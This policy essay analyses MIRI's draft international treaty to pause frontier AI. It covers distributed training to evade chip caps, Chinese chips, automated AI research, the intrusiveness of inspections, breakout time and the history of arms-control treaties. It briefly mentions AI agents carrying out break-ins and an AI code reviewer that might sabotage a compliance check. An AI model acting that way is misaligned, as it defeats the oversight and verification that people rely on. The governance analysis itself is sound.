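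By a rough calculation, a small site with sixteen H100s would spend less than a tenth of its time sending data over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The chips have enough memory to train a model with about 90 billion parameters. If each training step covers a million tokens (short pieces of text), a step takes about half a minute at half of peak speed, and 500 steps take nearly five hours. At two bytes per parameter, the update the site then shares is 180 gigabytes, which takes 24 minutes to send.

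A hundred such sites would have 1,600 chips and could reach MIRI's training ceiling in about a week if splitting up the work didn't reduce efficiency. In practice it would, and methods that work on small models may work less well on large ones. The draft treaty would count the sites as one cluster, so the project would be illegal, but inspectors would have much more trouble noticing it because each site would use about as much electricity as a small business.

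But spreading out the chips doesn't make them easier to buy. The project would still need 1,600 of them, worth about $48 million, and tracking from the factory would make them hard to obtain without leaving records. The project would also need people at many of the sites, any of whom might report it. Distributed training is therefore a bigger threat in a regime's first years, while many older chips are still unaccounted for.

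### China's own chips

Tracking advanced chips from the factory is easiest while a few companies outside China make nearly all of them, but that is changing. The Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese chips to take nine-tenths of that market.

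Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips but now has its own memory technology. Having its own memory matters because inspectors were supposed to be able to check chip production against the output of three foreign memory makers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, says the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

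The shortage is partly due to lithography. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an extreme ultraviolet machine, so Chinese factories print their best chips with older machines in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. If China succeeds by then or soon after, the supplement's estimate that copying the supply chain would take more than a decade will have been too long.

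China can weaken a regime with chips worse than Nvidia's by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix, for example, links 384 chips to make up for the lower speed of each one. This uses more electricity, but a government can choose to pay for it.

Every additional chip made in China weakens American export controls, because Washington has no say over who gets it. A treaty that included China could put inspectors in Huawei's supply chain as well as TSMC's. But the chip count would then depend on Beijing continuing to admit the inspectors, whereas today Washington and its allies can restrict most of the world's supply without China's consent.

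### Getting more out of existing models

A cap on training would leave existing models in use, and people keep finding ways to make them more capable. They write better instructions, give a model tools, let it reason for longer or add a little specialized training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that each of these techniques usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. At the pace of threefold a year, that equals one and a half to three years of progress, and the techniques often need very little computing power.

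Nobody knows how much more researchers could get out of existing models. Companies replace their underlying models about once a year, so researchers rarely study one for long. An exception was BERT, a language model from 2018 that thousands of researchers worked on for several years. A ban on new training would give researchers the time and motive to do the same with the models of 2026. Some forecasters think that targeted tests and past trends would show roughly how much those models could improve, but such methods are better at predicting steady progress than new techniques.

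Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone cut it about threefold. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Even if a treaty froze the number of chips, those chips could do more work each year.

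### AI that does AI research

One use for that capacity is AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all of it. Companies could soon run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips do more research, which could bring further gains. They think this could plausibly make progress accelerate without new hardware, and warn that rules based on computing power would quickly become outdated.

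Progress in AI software speeds up if efficiency improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows down if efficiency improves more slowly. The threshold is a doubling of efficiency for each doubling of the total research done. Above that threshold, the same chips can supply more than enough labour for the next doubling of research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that recent progress is almost exactly at this threshold. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two is:

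0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

A ratio above 1 means acceleration, and the estimate is about 3.5, though it is very uncertain. The second condition is that AI takes over new kinds of research task quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only humans can do will hold back everything else. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is the pace of efficiency gains, for which estimates vary widely. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which a treaty would restrict. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, expects these bottlenecks to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's collection, millions of AI researchers might still struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

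A training cap would probably slow automated research, but it might not stop it. AI already appears to be speeding up human work. Epoch AI looked at contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and measured the share of working days on which contributors completed code that would normally take very high effort. That share rose from about 2 percent in spring 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

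### Models that no cap can recall

MIRI's draft focuses on training, on the assumption that existing models are not dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would also have to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe in use or do a substantial part of AI research, and that these controls would be more invasive.

MIRI's draft depends on the assumption that existing models are too weak to do much toward building superintelligence, even with years of improvement in how people use them. That was reasonable for the models of August 2025 but is much harder to defend in December 2026. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace has held, the best models can now complete tasks about thirteen times as long as they could when MIRI made its assumption. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the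 warnings in *Pacing the Frontier* also cast doubt on the assumption. No model has caused a catastrophe, but that isn't enough to show that today's models are as weak as the draft requires.

A government could order a company to switch off a closed model, which runs only on the company's own computers. Such an order would not work once a developer had published the model's parameters, because anyone might have a copy. As of December 2026, the best models with public parameters are only months behind the best closed ones available to customers. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, and MIRI's draft would let their owner do so without inspection.

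A treaty could stop developers from publishing stronger models, which would still be very valuable. But each month of delay adds to the models already in circulation when the treaty takes effect. If one of them proved dangerous to run, a limit of sixteen chips would be too high, and lowering it would bring inspections closer to ordinary offices and homes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concedes that its plan depends on stopping AI development soon, and that the alternatives would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

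## How closely people and firms would be watched

How intrusive a chip regime would be depends on how many people it covers, what the monitor sees, who holds the information and what the monitor can make people do. These factors can vary independently. For example, a register of serial numbers could cover every chip owner in the world and reveal little about any of them, while an inspector who reads one company's training data may see its most valuable secrets.

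The table shows how five imaginary owners would fare under MIRI's draft.

| Owner | What inspectors would see | What the owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A gamer with one fast graphics card | Nothing | Obey the limits on training and research |
| A start-up with 24 H100s | The chips and how it uses them; code and data for larger training runs | Declare the chips, probably move them to a monitored site, and ask before larger training runs |
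| A cloud provider with 10,000 H100s | The same, plus power use, network traffic and perhaps a sample of customers' jobs | Accept continuous checks, and slow its network or switch off chips on request |
| A hospital group with 32 H100s | The same as at the start-up, possibly including patient records | The same as the start-up, unless it gets an exemption |
| An intelligence agency with 1,000 H100s | Mostly automated readings | Show that the chips are not doing forbidden work |

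A gamer would notice nothing, because one gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed would have to run for more than three years to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval.

The start-up's chips cost about $750,000 and could reach the approval level in five days, so it would need permission for most serious training. An American and a Chinese inspector would then review its code and data, which may be nearly all that a young AI company owns. It couldn't get down to sixteen chips by moving one server to a second office, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rules. If its business was building better general-purpose models, the research restrictions would put it out of business.

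A hospital with one or two servers would be exempt, and so would a larger hospital group's small diagnostic models. For a bigger model, the group would have to give inspectors supervised access to the training data. Scher and colleagues want safeguards against copying the data and a log of who looked at it, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology. These would make a training run easier to approve, but inspectors might still see patient records.

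Checks on a cloud provider would affect the most people, because they would reach its customers too. Inspectors who rerun a sample of jobs, or read what people ask a chatbot, would see the work of people who own no AI chips and may never have heard of the treaty.

The intelligence agency would face the lightest checks. Scher and colleagues expect that some agencies won't want any monitoring, which is partly why their draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites. They admit that this could hurt the treaty if other countries see it as unfair. Checking the agency more strictly than a start-up would also make more sense for security, because a secret government project is a far greater threat to the treaty.

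The technical body collects information about everyone the draft covers and passes all of it to the American and Chinese governments. The draft explicitly forbids the body to filter or withhold anything. A Brazilian start-up's declarations would therefore go to both governments.

### Inspections that already exist

Scher and colleagues defend their inspections by pointing to existing ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using 1,400 cameras, 23,000 seals, and about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. Seals work for uranium because it doesn't change in a closed container, but a sealed rack of chips can switch from answering questions to training a model within seconds. There are also an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, at least fourteen times the number of nuclear facilities the agency monitors.

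The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws the opposite lesson from nuclear controls. It says they took enormous effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training large models today, but they will become a less effective one each year if the number needed keeps falling.

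American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. These inspectors watch daily operations, much as MIRI wants inspectors to do at data centres. They work for the government that licenses the plant, not for a rival such as China, so the arrangement is a good model for a national law but a poor one for a treaty between rivals.

American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, so the government can stop work at a private business by withdrawing its inspectors. This shows that a democracy can accept permanent inspection. But monitoring AI chips could expose trade secrets or private messages, which inspecting carcasses does not.

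The closest precedent for surprise visits is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declared 97 weapons production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that country has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no country has ever used this power.

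MIRI's draft would rely on such visits much more. A country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But each visit would need the consent of every member of the governing council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The comparison with chemical weapons also fails because inspectors at a weapons plant mostly have to confirm that it has closed, while a data centre would stay open and need checking for as long as the treaty lasted.

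American export rules are a milder comparison for the chip-counting part of the regime. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centres with special approval to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. MIRI's draft calls for an updated register every 90 days, about twice as often. If the regime only counted chips, few companies would have much reason to object.

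### Restricting research

Chip limits don't stop people from finding better algorithms, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient ones. The technical body would classify each kind of work as controlled or banned. Researchers could do controlled work under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

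Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model may be a better way to train any model. Scher and colleagues leave the technical body to decide where to draw it. They also say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

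The draft enforces part of this through a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods on the list, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research. Someone who discovered a better algorithm in secret could therefore not use it on a large monitored cluster. Honest researchers would also need permission to try a new method above that threshold.

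The list does nothing about smaller experiments, which produce a lot of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations took less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's chip limit would let anyone do that work unobserved, so inspectors would have to watch the researchers themselves.

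The number of people involved is uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

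A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to protect the researcher from misconduct by foreign interrogators, but few people would expose a secret government project in front of their government's officials. The draft's whistleblower rules are more promising. They let people report confidentially, and anonymously if they choose, cancel any contract that forbids reporting, and protect whistleblowers and their families.

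*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check or support compliance. According to the paper, the best ways to find secret projects are likely to be whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme serves as a precedent. It awards whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies could also start making regular declarations of compliance immediately, each signed by at least five employees from different divisions, though these would not stop a competent cheat. Monitoring what chips are doing still needs considerable research.

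Some of the 28 methods are far more intrusive. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones. Governments could give them lie-detector tests, though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Unlike CIA employees, people who joined a software company did not accept such tests as part of the job.

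The paper informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier AI work to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. It calls this figure speculative. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the benefit comes from making the research illegal, and the more intrusive checks are for the few who continue anyway.

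That would change if AI systems did most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few people, leaving hardly anyone to interview or recruit as an informant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. But this would mean scanning models' prompts and answers, and people write many of those prompts.

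### Checks that reveal less

Inspectors mostly need yes-or-no answers, and a good check would tell them little else. How much a check reveals depends heavily on the method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider security cameras much less invasive than rerunning part of a customer's work. An inspector would also learn far less from a power sensor that recognizes training than from reading the training data.

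Automation can help when inspectors have to examine a company's code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an AI system read all the code at a high-risk company and report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. People would look at the code only when necessary. But the company might try to trick the AI reviewer, and the reviewer might be incompetent or even sabotage the check. Inspectors would also need proof that the company had submitted all its code.

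Other methods, such as confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, hide the data from the inspectors altogether. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that each of these methods weakens verification somewhat, and that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

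Slightly weaker monitoring may be worth using if it protects privacy and companies accept it instead of fighting it in court for years. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that governments are more likely to adopt monitoring that protects the privacy of those who follow the rules.

None of this protects information once the technical body has it, because MIRI's draft requires the body to hand everything to the American and Chinese governments. Privacy would therefore depend on what the equipment at the data centre records and sends. With the same sensors, sending only verdicts would be much less intrusive than sending raw readings.

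Rival governments would have to trust the sealed equipment, though. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) expects that if they don't, they may demand to see everything the chips do, or switch the chips off and let rivals check that they have no power. Better security engineering would also protect privacy, because governments that trust the equipment have less reason to ask for the data.

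### From data centres to homes

Critics fear that a regime that begins with data centres will end in people's homes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous AI system needs.
2. Inspectors therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller holdings.
3. Eventually a home computer is enough, so they have to monitor homes.
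4. The only alternative is to stop people from finding better algorithms, which means controlling what they study, write and say.
5. A regime that lasts long enough therefore becomes a police state.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) makes a detailed version of this case. It uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that training human-level AI should eventually take only about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is also MIRI's ceiling. The brain also runs on only 12 watts, so in principle a finished human-level system might run on a household device. We can't predict from either point when anyone will find the necessary algorithms.

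A treaty would slow the decline in the number of chips needed, but it would probably slow progress in hardware more than progress in algorithms. Matthew Barnett calculates that even if a ban raised the cost of making computer hardware by 1,000 percent, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. MIRI's draft would forbid much of that progress, and inspectors at a few chip factories could check whether new designs were faster. Small experiments with algorithms are much harder to stop, for the reasons already given.

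Instead of monitoring ever smaller clusters, governments could halt chip production, accept more risk or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as Rahman proposes. Peter Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites that might be training a model together. That might spare people an inspector's visit, but it would mean monitoring ordinary households' internet traffic.

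Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would avoid the problem by no longer trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes that society build defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to almost everyone. This would require much less surveillance, and it makes sense for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix their software. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against. Toner's approach also offers little help against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

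MIRI's researchers don't want to monitor homes either. Peter Barnett thinks regulating AI through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would mean the regime collapsed before it became a police state.

A government that thought human survival was at stake might still try to monitor homes. Scher and Thiergart name the loss of privacy as a cost of monitoring consumer hardware, but they expect the danger from AI to be "an overwhelming consideration in most cases". Scher is also the lead author of the treaty draft that calls such monitoring morally undesirable. People can sincerely hold both views, but in an emergency the fear of extinction would probably outweigh the moral objection.

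The best-known picture of where this could lead is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a device that everyone would have to wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to monitoring stations. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage as a warning. Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that it describes what stabilizing civilization would require if a sufficiently dangerous technology appeared. The freedom tag fairly illustrates policing a technology that anyone could use at home to destroy the world, but it has little to do with inspecting data centres.

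The claim about controlling thought is partly rhetorical, because governments can restrict research by controlling what people publish or sell. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they work for a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996.

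But such laws were never meant to guarantee that nobody was working on a forbidden idea. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the surveillance needed to be highly confident of finding every secret research project would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He is fairly optimistic about a government enforcing a ban at home, where deterring most people may be enough. Governments that distrust each other would want much more certainty.

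Even MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Soares, agree with the critics about a permanent regime. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they guess that holding humanity at its current level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Matthew Barnett also predicts a police state only if a pause lasts more than a few decades, and he calls that prediction uncertain. The police-state argument is therefore weak against Dario Amodei's extra year or two. It is a serious problem for MIRI, whose researchers think the wait could last decades. At the historical pace of progress, sixteen chips might be enough for a dangerous system in about eight years, long before such a wait ended.

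### Authoritarian rule

A regime could help an authoritarian government well before monitoring extended to people's homes. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that AI development without a treaty is more dangerous. Without one, they say, a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies, and between one and ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, those people could gain unrivalled economic and military power, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A treaty would give the world time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

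This is a strong reply to anyone who expects developers to learn to control superintelligence, though those people are the least likely to think a treaty is necessary. It is a strange reply for MIRI to rely on, because MIRI doesn't think developers will learn in time. If MIRI is right, the main danger is extinction, and there would be no dictator.

The reply also compares the treaty with an unregulated race, which is not the only alternative. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could likewise decide which systems were safe while several companies continued to compete, so nobody would control all the technology. He thinks this would be much harder internationally, because rival countries have no neutral regulator they both trust. He is most concerned about a single project or dominant country that both develops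 AI and decides who else may develop it.

MIRI's draft would forbid everyone from building superintelligence, so there would be no single project to build it. But the draft would concentrate the power to watch and forbid in two governments, one of which is already authoritarian. Countries with few or no chips would have little influence over the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who call these countries the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert". It also predicts that countries that import chips will resist the leverage such controls would give others.

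Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications. These are precedents for the powers they propose, but they don't show that such powers are safe, and they will do little to reassure critics of existing surveillance.

Policing research and chatbots is much more open to the charge of authoritarianism than counting chips is. A dictator gains little from knowing where each H100 is. He would gain far more from a list of the country's best AI researchers and the power to question them and control what they publish. Automatic filters on everything people ask a chatbot would also be more useful to him, because a government could quietly add political topics to the forbidden list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could misuse some of its methods for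 political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

Matthew Barnett adds that a totalitarian culture might outlive the regime that created it. His evidence is that eastern Germans are still more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. This shows that political habits can last, but voting for a socialist in a free election is not a sign of a totalitarian culture.

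Safeguards could make abuse harder. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. Scher and colleagues also favour transparency, along with narrow powers and control by several countries. Some of these safeguards would slow the regime. Under MIRI's draft, the thirty-day emergency power to lower the chip limit also lets the head of the technical body widen the definition of forbidden research overnight. That would be valuable if someone had just published a dangerous algorithm, but independent oversight is meant to restrain this kind of power.

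## Cheating, withdrawal and enforcement

A country can escape the limits of a chip treaty by cheating in secret or by withdrawing openly. Inspectors, sensors and whistleblowers help against secret cheating, but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, they can't stop a government that sends the inspectors home and starts training AI models. The outcome then depends on how long that government needs to build a dangerous system and what other countries do in the meantime.

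### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator would need to build a dangerous AI system, starting from what the regime permits. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States and five other powers aimed to keep Iran's breakout time to at least one year for about a decade.

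Turning natural uranium into enough material for a bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges of an old type, each of which does about one unit a year:

breakout time = 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 1 per year) ≈ 1 year

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months. Iran was running almost twice as many centrifuges as the deal later allowed, and it had tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Producing low-enriched uranium takes about 70 percent of the work of enriching to weapons grade, so the deal also capped the stock at 300 kilograms, far too little for a bomb.

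MIRI's draft sets no target for breakout time. It lets countries keep their chips, so a country that withdrew could quickly start large training runs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about two months to match a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the online critic's figure for the largest so far. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They weren't convinced that the extra time justified the shutdown, because they think monitoring can work.

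A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, would start from breakout time instead. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone attack people with biological weapons. Regulators would set the limits so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted AI would need an estimated two to three years to build dangerous AI. Even if the estimate was badly wrong, governments should still have about a year to react.

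Regulators could adjust the strongest model anyone may use and the number of chips anyone may hold. A stronger model with a given number of chips might allow the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice as many. If someone leaked a much more efficient algorithm, regulators could order companies to delete their strongest models and go back to the previous ones. The proposal already leaned towards deleting OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

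Breakout could be faster for AI than for uranium because a better model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't improve the centrifuges. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous AI system may therefore take much less time than the fifth before it. A violator would also start with much of the equipment. Iran had no bombs in 2015, and having some wouldn't have helped it make more, but companies and governments already own millions of AI chips, and nobody knows where all of them are.

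Breakout time is sensible to regulate because it determines whether anyone can respond to a violation. Inspectors could estimate Iran's by weighing its uranium and counting its centrifuges, but nobody can measure how far a model is from being dangerous. The target of two to three years may also be unachievable. The proposal's author thought that leading companies were one to two years from AI that fully improves itself, and that the best models with public parameters were six to eight months behind. Deleting every closed model would therefore leave a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months at today's pace. To be confident of meeting the target, governments would also have to take away a lot of chips.

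### Rules for leaving

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. A country may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", wording shared by several arms control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice and spend those months handing over or disabling its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this hardware requirement goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. Other countries may still use force against a country that has withdrawn if it later works toward superintelligence.

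A country that left because the rules were too expensive might comply, but one that left to build superintelligence wouldn't, so the length of the notice period would hardly matter in that case. In twelve months, 100,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one after another.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because of the danger from countries outside the treaty. Such a country could buy enough chips to match the members' limit and begin to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, so with a longer notice period, the country could overtake the members while they were still bound by the treaty. Four months is fairly short by international standards. In a set of 86 agreements that Finke cites, only about 28 percent had shorter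 notice periods.

The recommendations differ mainly because a shorter notice period better protects members from an outsider but leaves everyone else less protected from a member that leaves. Finke assumes that members can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. MIRI's treaty would deny outsiders chips and allow force against them, so its members should have less need for a quick exit.

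If a treaty had no rule on leaving, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would provide one. Members can end any treaty if they all agree. Otherwise, a member may leave only if the members intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the member leaving must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one member can give the others grounds to suspend or end the treaty.

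The convention also allows a country to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. That seems doubtful, because anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

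### What happened to earlier treaties

| Agreement | In force | Time limit | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | 25 years, then none | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | None | 6 months | The United States left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | None | 3 months | Nobody has left; the Soviet Union cheated |
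| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | None | 6 months | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | None | 90 days | Nobody has left; some members have cheated |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2015 | 10 to 15 years for the main limits | None | The United States left in 2018; Iran then broke the limits |

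The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is the most encouraging precedent. Its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, and only one of about 190, North Korea, has left. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months were up. In January 2003, it blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency for its decision to leave, and said it had only one day of the notice period left. It tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons, though many members don't recognize its withdrawal.

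The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission for such disputes proved ineffective, according to *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, a Deep Cuts brief on what could replace the old treaties. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that it didn't bind China.

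The Iran deal's main limits on centrifuges were due to last about ten years and those on uranium about fifteen, so critics argued that the deal only postponed an Iranian bomb. It collapsed before those limits expired. Inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2024 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

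New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, which the Biden administration agreed to at the last minute in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Around that time, the arms control specialist Ed Ifft warned that the two sides might "fritter away" the remaining years. They did, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), Trump had declined to take up a proposal from Russian President Vladimir Putin.

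A treaty can last without every member obeying it. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, but members have broken both. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

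Seven agreements are too few to prove much, but they are evidence against some explanations. Agreements can fail without an end date, as the INF and ABM treaties did. They can also fail despite good inspections, since Iran was passing its inspections when the United States left the nuclear deal. Whether an agreement is legally binding may matter more. Deep Cuts calls binding treaties the most stable form of arms control, and notes that the ABM Treaty guided American missile defence policy for more than two decades. The Iran deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never ratified, and the United States left it within three years.

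The most convincing explanation is how much members wanted the weapons they had given up. Chemical weapons are of little use to most modern armies, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never tried to build a bomb. The great-power treaties that collapsed had limited weapons that at least one side came to want. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, says some strategists came to see the ABM and INF treaties as too restrictive. A third country was often part of the reason. President Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states, and Petrovics (2026) lists three-way competition as one reason nuclear cooperation has declined.

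On this evidence, an AI treaty would be fragile, because governments want AI for their economies as well as their armies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's counting and capping of weapons to such a general technology. It also argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing others while it tries to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that better verification can't settle who keeps the lead. Washington might reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

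MIRI would reply that superintelligence is different because it would kill its owners too. If leaders believe this, they have even less reason to want superintelligence than to want nerve gas, and the treaty could last. But the treaty would then depend on every new American president and Chinese leader sharing that belief, which would become harder with each year that passed without a disaster.

### How likely a breakdown is

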